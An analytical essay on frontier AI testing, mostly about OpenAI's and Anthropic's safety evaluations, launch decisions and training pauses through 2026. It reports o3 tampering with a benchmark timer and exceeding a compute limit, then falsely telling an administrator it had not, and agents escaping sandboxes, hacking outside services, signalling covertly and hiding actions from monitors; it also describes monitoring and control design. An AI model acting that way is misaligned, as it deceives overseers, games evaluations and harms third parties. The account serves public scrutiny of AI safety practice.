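According to OpenAI's system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini, METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, spent 15 days evaluating the two models. METR must have started by 1 April if it finished before the launch. Fifteen days is about a twelfth of GPT-4's six months, but more than twice the "less than a week" that some testers reportedly had. METR also had better access than it did for GPT-4.5 in February 2025, when it received an earlier checkpoint a week before release.

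METR still considered the testing time relatively short. It had used only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, and it expected more effort to produce higher scores. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's newest AI models* quotes these caveats. METR estimated that o3 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half. This was above METR's projection from earlier models, and the caveats suggest that the true figure was higher.

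The evaluators also caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of its attempts. In one task, o3 had to make a GPU operation run faster. In 5 of 24 attempts, it tampered with the scoring instead, for example by altering the timer so that the operation appeared to take almost no time.

METR saw no sign in o3's outputs that the model was deliberately hiding its abilities. But such behaviour might not show in the outputs, and OpenAI acknowledged that detecting it reliably would probably require access to the model's internal reasoning. Another two weeks with the same access might have produced a better estimate of o3's abilities without settling whether the model was hiding any.

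Apollo Research tested o3 for deception. In one test, it gave the model 100 computing credits for an urgent training job that needed more, and told it not to change the limit. o3 raised the limit to 500. When an administrator asked about the unusual allocation, o3 falsely replied that it had stayed within the original limit. Apollo thought such behaviour was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm but could cause smaller harms, such as a model concealing its mistakes in a user's code.

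OpenAI published no dates for Apollo's work, so outsiders can't tell whether Apollo had days or weeks. METR and Apollo both judged catastrophic harm from o3 unlikely, and neither recommended against the launch. They did have reservations about how much anyone could conclude from the tests.

METR's access improved after o3. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the test results might be misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, the model's raw reasoning and a version without the usual guardrails (METR, 2026). But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published, which makes it harder to know whether an evaluator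 can tell the public when it is unhappy with its access.

### When is it enough to test an earlier version?

OpenAI defended the shorter schedule by saying that it used automated tests and tested checkpoints before training ended. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test a checkpoint and then release a different version. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

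Automation saves a lot of time on some tests. For o3, OpenAI collected over 100 hacking challenges and ran each one 16 times. A company can repeat such a test on every checkpoint without asking its experts to start again. But it can't automate a test for a danger nobody has thought of, so it also needs people like White to experiment with the model.

Testing an earlier version of a model is enough to assess a dangerous capability if that version is far below the threshold and the remaining training is unlikely to close the gap. This was the case for o3's hacking ability. OpenAI's testers asked the model to attack two simulated computer networks. It failed at both, even with hints, and succeeded only when they gave it part of the solution in code. A modest improvement in the last weeks of training was unlikely to raise its hacking rating to High.

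The margin below the High threshold was much smaller in biology. OpenAI concluded that o3 didn't reach High, but wrote that several tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A small improvement could therefore matter, so the final version needed testing too. OpenAI ran a last set of automated tests on the versions it planned to launch and gave outside assessors access to those versions, but METR did its 15 days of work on earlier checkpoints.

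The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had not kept up its commitment to build customised versions of its models to test for misuse. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The o3 system card, published after the article, partly addresses this criticism. OpenAI tested a "helpful-only" version of o3, trained not to refuse requests, and found that it could put together information about every stage of creating a biological threat. The launch version consistently refused to help with operational planning. A determined attacker could remove a model's refusals and also train it on specialist biology data, but the card reports no test of o3 with that extra training.

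Before o3, OpenAI had already relied on tests of earlier versions of its models. The Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, never received the final version of GPT-4. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that the final version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, two areas in which weaknesses had limited the earlier versions in the tests. In December 2024 Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that OpenAI's published results for o1 didn't reflect the model it had released. The practice was a weakness in the reviews of both GPT-4 and o3, so it is a poor explanation of what got worse between them.

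Developers keep adjusting refusals and other behaviour until shortly before launch. Late changes made GPT-4o better at refusing to identify speakers by voice, but such changes can also make a model's behaviour worse, so a company should test behaviour and safeguards on the exact version it intends to release.

Testing checkpoints shortens the launch delay because much of the review happens during training. It probably saves little on idle hardware, since most of the training cluster can start its next job once a model is finished.

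### Safety documents that came late

OpenAI published o3's system card at launch, but developers released several other models in 2025 without one. OpenAI launched its research tool Deep Research in February and GPT-4.1 in April before publishing safety reports on them, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and so didn't need its own system card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a model card about three weeks later. It said that the first release was experimental and that the documentation would come with general availability, although the public could already use the model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its model card in August. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not published the results at launch. A missing document doesn't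 prove that a company skipped its tests, and none of these explanations mentions computing costs. But outsiders can't check a company's claim that it tested a model properly until they see the results. In 2026, the forum post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* reported finding no public safety tests for GPT-5.4 Pro. It described the model as highly unlikely to pose catastrophic risks but objected to the precedent.

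### The update that flattered users

OpenAI regularly gives the models in ChatGPT further training to improve their personality and helpfulness, and had done so five times with GPT-4o by May 2025. The update it released on 24 and 25 April made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI wrote that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law collected users' reports from the time, including one that ChatGPT had endorsed a decision to stop taking medication.

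The fault came from the way OpenAI rewarded the model in reinforcement learning. The company combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

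Two kinds of evidence favoured the launch. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, in which it gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users who tried the update seemed to like it.

The A/B test was a poor check for this fault. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind it had just used to train the model. A model that has learned to win approval by flattering people should do well in a test that measures approval. The good result therefore gave OpenAI little independent evidence that the new model was better for users.

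OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some testers said the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its change in tone and style. They didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. The deployment process had no specific test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users, not for harm to someone who trusted the model's advice.

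OpenAI then followed the favourable numbers rather than the testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call". The company identified the decision-makers only as "we". In July 2025 Georgetown Law was still asking who had authorised the release and how the approval process had worked.

### Withdrawal and promised changes

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and watched users' reactions over the weekend. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days from the start of the release.

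That was a fast response, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and didn't mention the testers' doubts, which OpenAI disclosed in the longer account on 2 May. Someone who read only the first explanation would have taken the episode for a training mistake that nobody had noticed before launch.

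In the second account, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems such as deception, hallucination and unsuitable personality block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to describe known limitations even for small updates.

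These promises address the failure OpenAI described, especially the rule that a tester's judgement can block a launch. It is harder to tell whether the company kept them. Three months later, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only general descriptions of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

OpenAI released the update despite its testers' doubts, and it named no rival, launch date or investor as a reason. Georgetown Law pointed to the general commercial incentive to make chatbots that people enjoy using. Compute costs are an especially poor explanation for the release, because the update was a new version of a model that was already serving customers. If OpenAI had waited, the old version would have kept running on the same accelerators, leaving hardly any of them idle.

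### How strong the evidence is in each case

The evidence that OpenAI set aside testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update is stronger than the evidence that it tested o3 inadequately. The GPT-4o account comes from OpenAI itself, which had little reason to invent an embarrassing story about its own testers. The complaints about o3 come from anonymous people whose exact roles and access outsiders can't check. Those complaints are still credible because eight people made them and METR publicly made a similar point about its own time with the model.

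OpenAI admitted that testers thought the model felt wrong, but it didn't report that any of them had recommended holding it back. Google's reviewers reportedly went further with Bard and concluded that it wasn't ready. OpenAI chose what to disclose, and it didn't say how many testers had doubts or how strongly they expressed them.

More time would probably have helped o3's testers, who could have tried better scaffolds and spent longer with the final version. For the GPT-4o update, two more weeks of the same A/B test might only have produced more thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI needed a test for flattery, or a decision-maker willing to delay the launch because experienced testers felt uneasy.

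## OpenAI's training pauses and the delay of Astra, 2026

OpenAI refused to give its GPT-4o testers more time in 2024. In the summer of 2026, with far larger computing contracts to pay for, it stopped some of its training for two weeks, held back its largest planned RL run and delayed the release of a model called Astra. In September it again stopped training its most capable models, for 11 days. Training pauses leave accelerators idle, so a company that made such decisions based on its computing costs would have resisted both pauses.

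### From the Hugging Face attack to Astra's launch

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped research jobs in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its staff used the time to close security gaps in the training systems and to monitor more of the models' activity there. OpenAI explained these steps on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but it gave no start or end date for the two-week pause.

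OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the attack. But on the night of 6 August, after several days of new test results, the company concluded that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for the model in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a halt in development for models rated Critical. A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

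By 18 August OpenAI was running smaller training jobs again, but its largest planned RL run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. OpenAI said the larger runs it held back longest were for training future versions of Astra, so this part of the pause mainly delayed Astra's successors.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it announced the problem. Outsiders can't tell how long the delay was, because OpenAI had not published a launch date.

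OpenAI reported good results from its tests of the finished model. In one test based on the Hugging Face attack, it gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI didn't publish a result for the July version of Astra, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the extra weeks.

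### A second pause and a shelved model

On 20 September a research model in training found a configuration error in OpenAI's DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It resumed RL training and internal inference on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

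During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. The agents found and exploited unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the setup of OpenAI's services to escape their sandboxes (the sealed-off environments where the models work), move between systems and reach the live internet. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* describes an experiment in which agents in separate environments passed information to each other without a network connection, through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. It now trains its frontier models on stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet.

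Outside evaluators also found problems. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, disclosed in October that an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

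While the second pause was still in force, OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters on 28 September. In internal tests, the model had sometimes gone beyond what it was authorised to do. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the original Astra for staying within such limits.

### What stopped and what continued

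OpenAI wrote in its policy newsletter that the August measures were "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products." Its posts describe in some detail what happened to each kind of work.

| Work | July to early September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Research jobs in which a frontier model could run code or reach the internet | Immediate halt, then case-by-case restarts under new controls |
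| RL training on the latest models intended for release | Two-week halt |
| Largest planned RL run | On hold until 28 August |
| Smaller-scale training and evaluations | In progress by 18 August, under stricter controls |
| Astra training and evaluations | Some in progress on 18 August, but a significant number of jobs on hold |
| Safety and alignment research | First in line to move to the new, more secure systems |
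| Some small experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September |
| Products for customers | No interruption |

OpenAI did not mention a halt to pretraining in its posts. Continuing pretraining would make sense, because a model at that stage only predicts text and has no tools it could use to attack anything. If pretraining did continue, one of the largest uses of accelerators went on throughout the summer.

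The September pause was shorter but broader, covering evaluation and internal inference as well as RL training, though only for the most capable models. OpenAI described the suspended inference as internal, which suggests that customers kept their access to Astra. The pause also created some demand for accelerators, because the agents that attacked OpenAI's defences needed them.

The only known account of where the freed accelerators went comes from Sam Altman. According to The Deep View, he told the journalist Alex Heath that the slowdown had moved significant computing power and a significant number of researchers to alignment research and monitoring. The subtitle of Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) also refers to resources shifted towards safety. If Altman is right, safety researchers gained GPUs through the pause, whereas the Superalignment team had requested them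 without success two years earlier, despite OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute. Given that history, a figure would make Altman's account easier to trust, but he did not give one.

### Were the accelerators idle?

A week after Astra's launch, OpenAI had too few accelerators to serve everyone who wanted to pay for it. On 10 September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan, which allows 20 times as much use as the Plus plan. Existing subscribers kept their accounts. Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of product, said that the Pro plan put the most strain on the company's systems. He had called demand for Astra "unprecedented" the day before, according to Osmonbekov's *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (2026).

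OpenAI was short of accelerators even though its available computing had grown, by its own account, from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. It had last closed a paid plan to new customers for lack of capacity in 2023. Astra can operate a desktop computer as a person would, filling in forms and moving through web pages. OpenAI warned that the model could use up a subscriber's allowance faster than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

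OpenAI therefore probably did not leave large numbers of usable accelerators switched off during the second pause, which began ten days after the freeze on subscriptions. Accelerators used for RL should also be easier than most to switch to serving customers, because many of them already run inference. Most of this hardware was probably not idle, since the company had other uses for it once the planned work stopped.

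However, no source reports that OpenAI moved its training accelerators to ChatGPT. Some may have been in clusters that it couldn't quickly connect to its customer systems, or didn't want to connect while it was still closing security gaps. Location can matter as well. Constantin reported in *OpenAI pauses $200 ChatGPT Pro sign-ups as Astra demand strains its systems* (2026) that OpenAI offered no EU data zone for Astra. This was a second difficulty for businesses in Europe that wanted to buy it, and a spare cluster in Texas would not have solved it.

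The shortage is weaker evidence about August, because Astra had not yet launched and the rush of customers that caused the freeze came after the launch. OpenAI may have had some spare capacity in the weeks when it stopped the most training.

The subscription freeze makes large-scale idleness less likely, but it also means that whatever idleness there was cost OpenAI more than usual.

The launch added to the shortage. Osmonbekov reported that OpenAI at first gave Astra to only a handful of business customers to give itself time to add capacity. A company short of hardware has a reason to launch slowly, even though a large compute bill might push it to launch quickly. OpenAI would eventually need the revenue from Astra, but it couldn't earn that revenue without accelerators to run the model.

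### What the published cost figures cover

Three descriptions of cost appeared alongside the August announcement, but none described the cost of the pause itself.

OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research." This refers to both the engineering work of rebuilding its research systems and the research that work delayed. OpenAI did not give a figure for the cost.

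OpenAI wrote that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors, and that the share varies greatly from job to job. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. When they detect something suspicious, OpenAI's software passes the case to larger AI systems, which use far more computing to examine what the model did and the reasoning behind it. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary and the staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are supposed to pause the job.

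OpenAI requires this monitoring for all RL training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Since 7 August, it has also required the monitoring whenever Astra uses tools internally. The 20% therefore applies to only part of OpenAI's computing, and to only part of an RL run. If two thirds of a run's accelerators generate attempts and the rest update the model, monitoring the attempts adds about 13% to the run's total. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* overstates the figure by treating it as a 20% increase in the cost of development. It also reports that OpenAI doesn't plan to pass the cost of monitoring directly to customers.

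Monitoring continues after a pause ends, so it may well cost more than the pause in the long run. If OpenAI monitored inference running on 30,000 accelerators and needed another 6,000 to do so, the additional accelerators would cost $360,000 a day, or $131 million a year, at an illustrative $2.50 an hour each. After about eight months, this would exceed the $84 million cost of leaving 100,000 accelerators completely idle for two weeks. OpenAI also runs similar monitoring on customers' use of Astra but hasn't published the added cost.

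The third figure, $4 million to $15 million, comes from outside experts who spoke to Fortune in early August. Forlini reports it as their estimate of the cost of the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The experts gave it before OpenAI announced the two-week pause, and it doesn't cover lost training time or the investigators' salaries. Forlini cautioned that nobody outside OpenAI could know the total.

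OpenAI has published the length of the pauses but not how many accelerators they left without work, so outsiders can't calculate what either pause cost. At $2.50 an hour each, 100,000 completely idle accelerators would cost $66 million over 11 days. That is about half a day's cash burn for OpenAI, which reportedly expected to burn about $45 billion in 2026, or $123 million a day. Even if the pauses affected several times as many accelerators at a higher hourly price, OpenAI could probably still have afforded them, given its expected cash burn.

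### Why OpenAI stopped

OpenAI said it slowed down because its models were becoming dangerous faster than it could make them safe. Altman said no single incident had led to the slowdown. The company's most powerful models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they acted against their intended goals, and were advancing faster than expected. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company wanted to be extremely confident that it understood what its new models could do.

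The pattern of the pauses supports this explanation. OpenAI first stopped the dangerous jobs, in which models could run code or reach the internet, and restarted each one after checking it. It left its products running. The October disclosures are stronger evidence, since OpenAI's own agents found real ways out of their sandboxes during the second pause. A company pausing for show would not have needed to look for embarrassing flaws, let alone publish them.

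OpenAI had also already made a public commitment that it would have broken by carrying on as before once it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra. That commitment helps explain why it slowed work on Astra in August, but doesn't fully explain the earlier halt, which began after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But some of its measures plainly were a reaction, because it halted certain research jobs immediately after the attack, according to its own post.

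OpenAI also had legal and political reasons to stop training. Its agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and by October it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by the agents. Any that had suffered damage might have had grounds for a claim. In August, members of Congress were stepping up their efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office. If OpenAI had continued training and then caused a second attack, it would have been in a very weak position with courts and lawmakers.

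This motive is hard to separate from concern for safety, because both would lead to the same action. Political exposure better explains the publicity. OpenAI could have improved its sandboxes quietly, but it told the White House about Astra and briefed journalists on the pause. It also called its decision "pacing", the word used in a public letter that asked the government to help build ways of slowing frontier AI if necessary. Pachocki had signed the letter, and OpenAI had endorsed it, according to Fortune (2026).

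The expected share offering could have influenced OpenAI in either direction. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors want new models and the revenue they bring, which is a reason to keep training. They also dislike lawsuits and investigations, and another attack shortly before an offering could have done more damage than a few weeks' delay. Demand for Astra was high enough that OpenAI turned away people willing to pay $200 a month, which makes it less likely that the company wanted an excuse for disappointing growth.

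The dates don't fit well with the idea that OpenAI paused training because it needed the accelerators for something else, although it did have a shortage, and a safety pause would have been a flattering way to present one. OpenAI restarted its largest RL run on 28 August, six days before it released Astra. If it had mainly wanted to free accelerators for customers, it would have kept the run on hold through the launch, when it needed them most. The new monitoring also used more computing.

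Safety is therefore the best-supported explanation for the pauses, and legal and political exposure was probably a second reason. None of the sources attributes the pauses to a shortage of accelerators or reports that anyone at OpenAI argued against pausing because of accelerator costs. OpenAI's posts don't describe what its safety staff asked for, so it is unknown whether they wanted a longer pause than they got.

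### Critics, and rivals that kept going

The pause lasted only two weeks, and OpenAI continued much of its work throughout, as it had said itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. A reader who took the headlines to mean that OpenAI had stopped developing AI would have been badly misled.

Other critics thought OpenAI had acted too late. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator popular in the AI industry, asked whether the companies' pauses were a success for the pacing letter and added, "Next time let's do it proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events." Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said that closely watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other notes on a message board that the company's staff didn't know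 about. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it had focused its monitoring on the jobs it considered most dangerous and had not covered every job in which models used tools.

These are fair criticisms of OpenAI's earlier precautions, but whether two weeks was long enough depends on whether the repairs worked. The repairs may have been incomplete, since a model got past OpenAI's network restrictions on 20 September, less than four weeks after the company restarted its largest run under the new requirements. However, OpenAI contained that incident and then stopped more of its work than it had in July.

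On 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic argued that it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Axios called the disagreement a "script flip", because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public. But Anthropic announced its own training pauses within weeks, and at the end of November it postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported.

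In an essay of 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that pausing alone in September had hurt OpenAI's competitive position, and that the company often had to make such decisions without knowing whether others followed comparable standards. They proposed shared standards so that more careful companies wouldn't fall behind, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). The argument is reasonable, but OpenAI gave no evidence that it had lost customers or research, and in the weeks before the pause its problem had been too many customers. The pause may still have hurt OpenAI, since a delayed RL run would reduce sales of later models rather than of Astra. That harm would come from losing ground to rivals, so OpenAI would have suffered it even if the accelerators had been free.

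### A slower schedule by design

On 18 November OpenAI made some of its emergency measures routine with a policy that requires stronger evidence, throughout training, that a model behaves as intended. OpenAI acknowledged that the requirements slow its releases but said they also give it more confidence to proceed, according to IT之家.

The policy also describes a system called Control Room, which lets OpenAI cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs its models, so it works even if a research team hasn't written its own off switch. If staff can use it to stop one suspicious job at a time, they may less often need to halt everything while they investigate, which would make a cautious decision less expensive and so easier to make.

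A predictable delay should also waste less hardware than the halts of July and September, when OpenAI had to find new work for its accelerators without notice. OpenAI will still lose some sales by releasing its models later, and it hasn't said how many weeks the new requirements add to a typical release.

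## Anthropic in 2026: a dropped pledge to pause and a withheld model

OpenAI held back Astra because it had promised in writing to halt development of any model it rated Critical. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023 but withdrew it in February 2026. Six weeks later it announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, and gave it only to selected organisations. Anthropic said the model's hacking abilities made a general release too risky. OpenAI suggested to investors that Anthropic might not have had enough accelerators to serve the model. If so, a shortage of computing power helped delay the launch, even though large compute bills are supposed to push companies to launch sooner.

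### The old pledge and the new one

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The pledge did not depend on what other companies did. In October 2024 the company described it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

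Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the promise depend on competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to delay if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case and Anthropic can't yet match it.

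Suppose Anthropic and a rival both have highly capable models, but Anthropic has no significant lead and the rival has no strong safety case. Neither promise would apply. Under the old policy, Anthropic would still have had to pause if its own safeguards were inadequate.

The new promises also depend on what counts as "highly capable". In version 3.0, this meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic revised the threshold in April and again in July. It now says a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly sped up research but other sources of progress slowed enough to keep the overall pace constant. Anthropic wants to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it admits is hard to define. But the clarification excludes a case in which a reader of version 3.0 might have expected a pause.

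In April Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. This allows Anthropic to pause, but outsiders can't hold it to a commitment only to consider pausing.

### Competition was a stated reason

Anthropic argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because companies with weaker protections would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

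Anthropic (2026) also described practical difficulties when it announced the new policy. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. This gave it a weak case for asking governments and other companies to act. US politics had also turned towards competitiveness and growth, and one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called its own highest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible".

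Anthropic told Business Insider that its decision to drop the pledge reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to the news site Firstpost.

Anthropic did not list the cost of idle accelerators among its reasons for dropping the pledge. It did write that it had introduced its current safeguards at a reasonable cost and that this might not be possible with stricter ones, but that refers to the cost of the safeguards themselves. A pause under the old pledge would have stopped training while Anthropic kept paying for reserved capacity, so the company had a financial reason to want more freedom to keep training. Neither the policy nor the announcement shows that its leaders considered this.

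Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure, an explanation he considered oversimplified but not wrong. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and it changed the rule openly before having to apply it, which is better than ignoring it later. But the old pledge would have been most valuable when competitors made it hard to keep, and Anthropic has now given itself an exception for that situation.

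### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its own staff an early version of Mythos on 24 February, the day the new policy took effect, according to hugobowne's summary of the model's system card. The dates alone don't show that one decision depended on the other.

The public learned about Mythos in March because Anthropic had left draft blog posts in an unsecured data store. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* that Anthropic considered the model far ahead of any other in hacking ability. The company planned to give it first to organisations that defend computer systems, so they could strengthen their code before attackers had similar tools.

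The drafts gave cost as a second reason for a slow release. They said Mythos was "very expensive for us to serve" and that Anthropic was working to make it "much more efficient before any general release", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). Anthropic told Fortune these were early drafts, so they may not have reflected its final position. They are still the best evidence that Anthropic considered the cost of running the model in its plans, because it wrote them before it had a public decision to defend.

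Anthropic emphasised risk when it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. It wrote in the system card that it had decided against general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities. It gave a limited set of partners access for defensive work through its Project Glasswing programme. According to hugobowne's summary, Anthropic restricted the model because of its hacking abilities, not because the Responsible Scaling Policy required it to.

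OpenAI sent its investors a memo the next day. Ghaffary reported in *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic* that the memo cited the analyst Ben Thompson, who had suggested that computing constraints may have affected the decision to restrict the release. This is more cautious than the claim sometimes attributed to the memo, that a lack of computing caused the restriction. OpenAI doesn't appear to have offered evidence of its own.

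OpenAI also stood to benefit from the theory. The memo's subject line was "Compute is the ballgame", Kim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI estimated that Anthropic ended 2025 with 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, compared with OpenAI's 1.9, and used the gap to defend its own heavy spending. When asked to respond, Anthropic pointed reporters to a statement by its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, about a new deal for computing capacity, Quartz (2026) reported. The statement didn't address the reason for the restricted release.

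### How a shortage of accelerators can favour delay

Thompson developed his argument a few days later in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*. Anthropic was already short of capacity for its existing models, and users were complaining that Claude had got worse. A wide release of Mythos would have taken accelerators away from those models. Subscribers would have made the shortage especially bad because they pay a fixed fee regardless of use. Limiting Mythos to a few large companies that could pay well avoided this problem.

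In July, Anthropic charged twice as much per token for Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, as for Opus 4.8. If Mythos 5 needs more than twice as much accelerator time per token, each accelerator earns less running it than running Opus, provided there are enough customers for Opus. For example, if 30,000 accelerators each earned $5 an hour running Opus, and Mythos 5 needed three times as much accelerator time per token, moving them all to Mythos 5 would reduce their revenue from $150,000 an hour to $100,000, a loss of $1.2 million a day. Anthropic hasn't published the actual ratio, so the example shows only that a better model can earn less from the same scarce hardware.

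Thompson saw another commercial benefit in keeping Mythos from the public, since competitors would have fewer opportunities to copy it. Competitors can train cheaper models on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to do this with Claude. Thompson also accepted that models like Mythos would become a real security threat, if Mythos wasn't one already, and he supported giving defenders access first.

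### What would separate risk from a lack of capacity

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the public got Fable 5, the first widely available model of the Mythos class. Vetted partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. The two should cost about the same to run, so concern about misuse, rather than a shortage of accelerators, can explain why Anthropic gave the public only the version with strong safeguards.

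The comparison doesn't show why the public had to wait until June, because both conditions had changed since April. Anthropic had built stronger safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), it had also signed new computing deals, reportedly including one with Elon Musk's xAI, after struggling to serve customers at peak hours.

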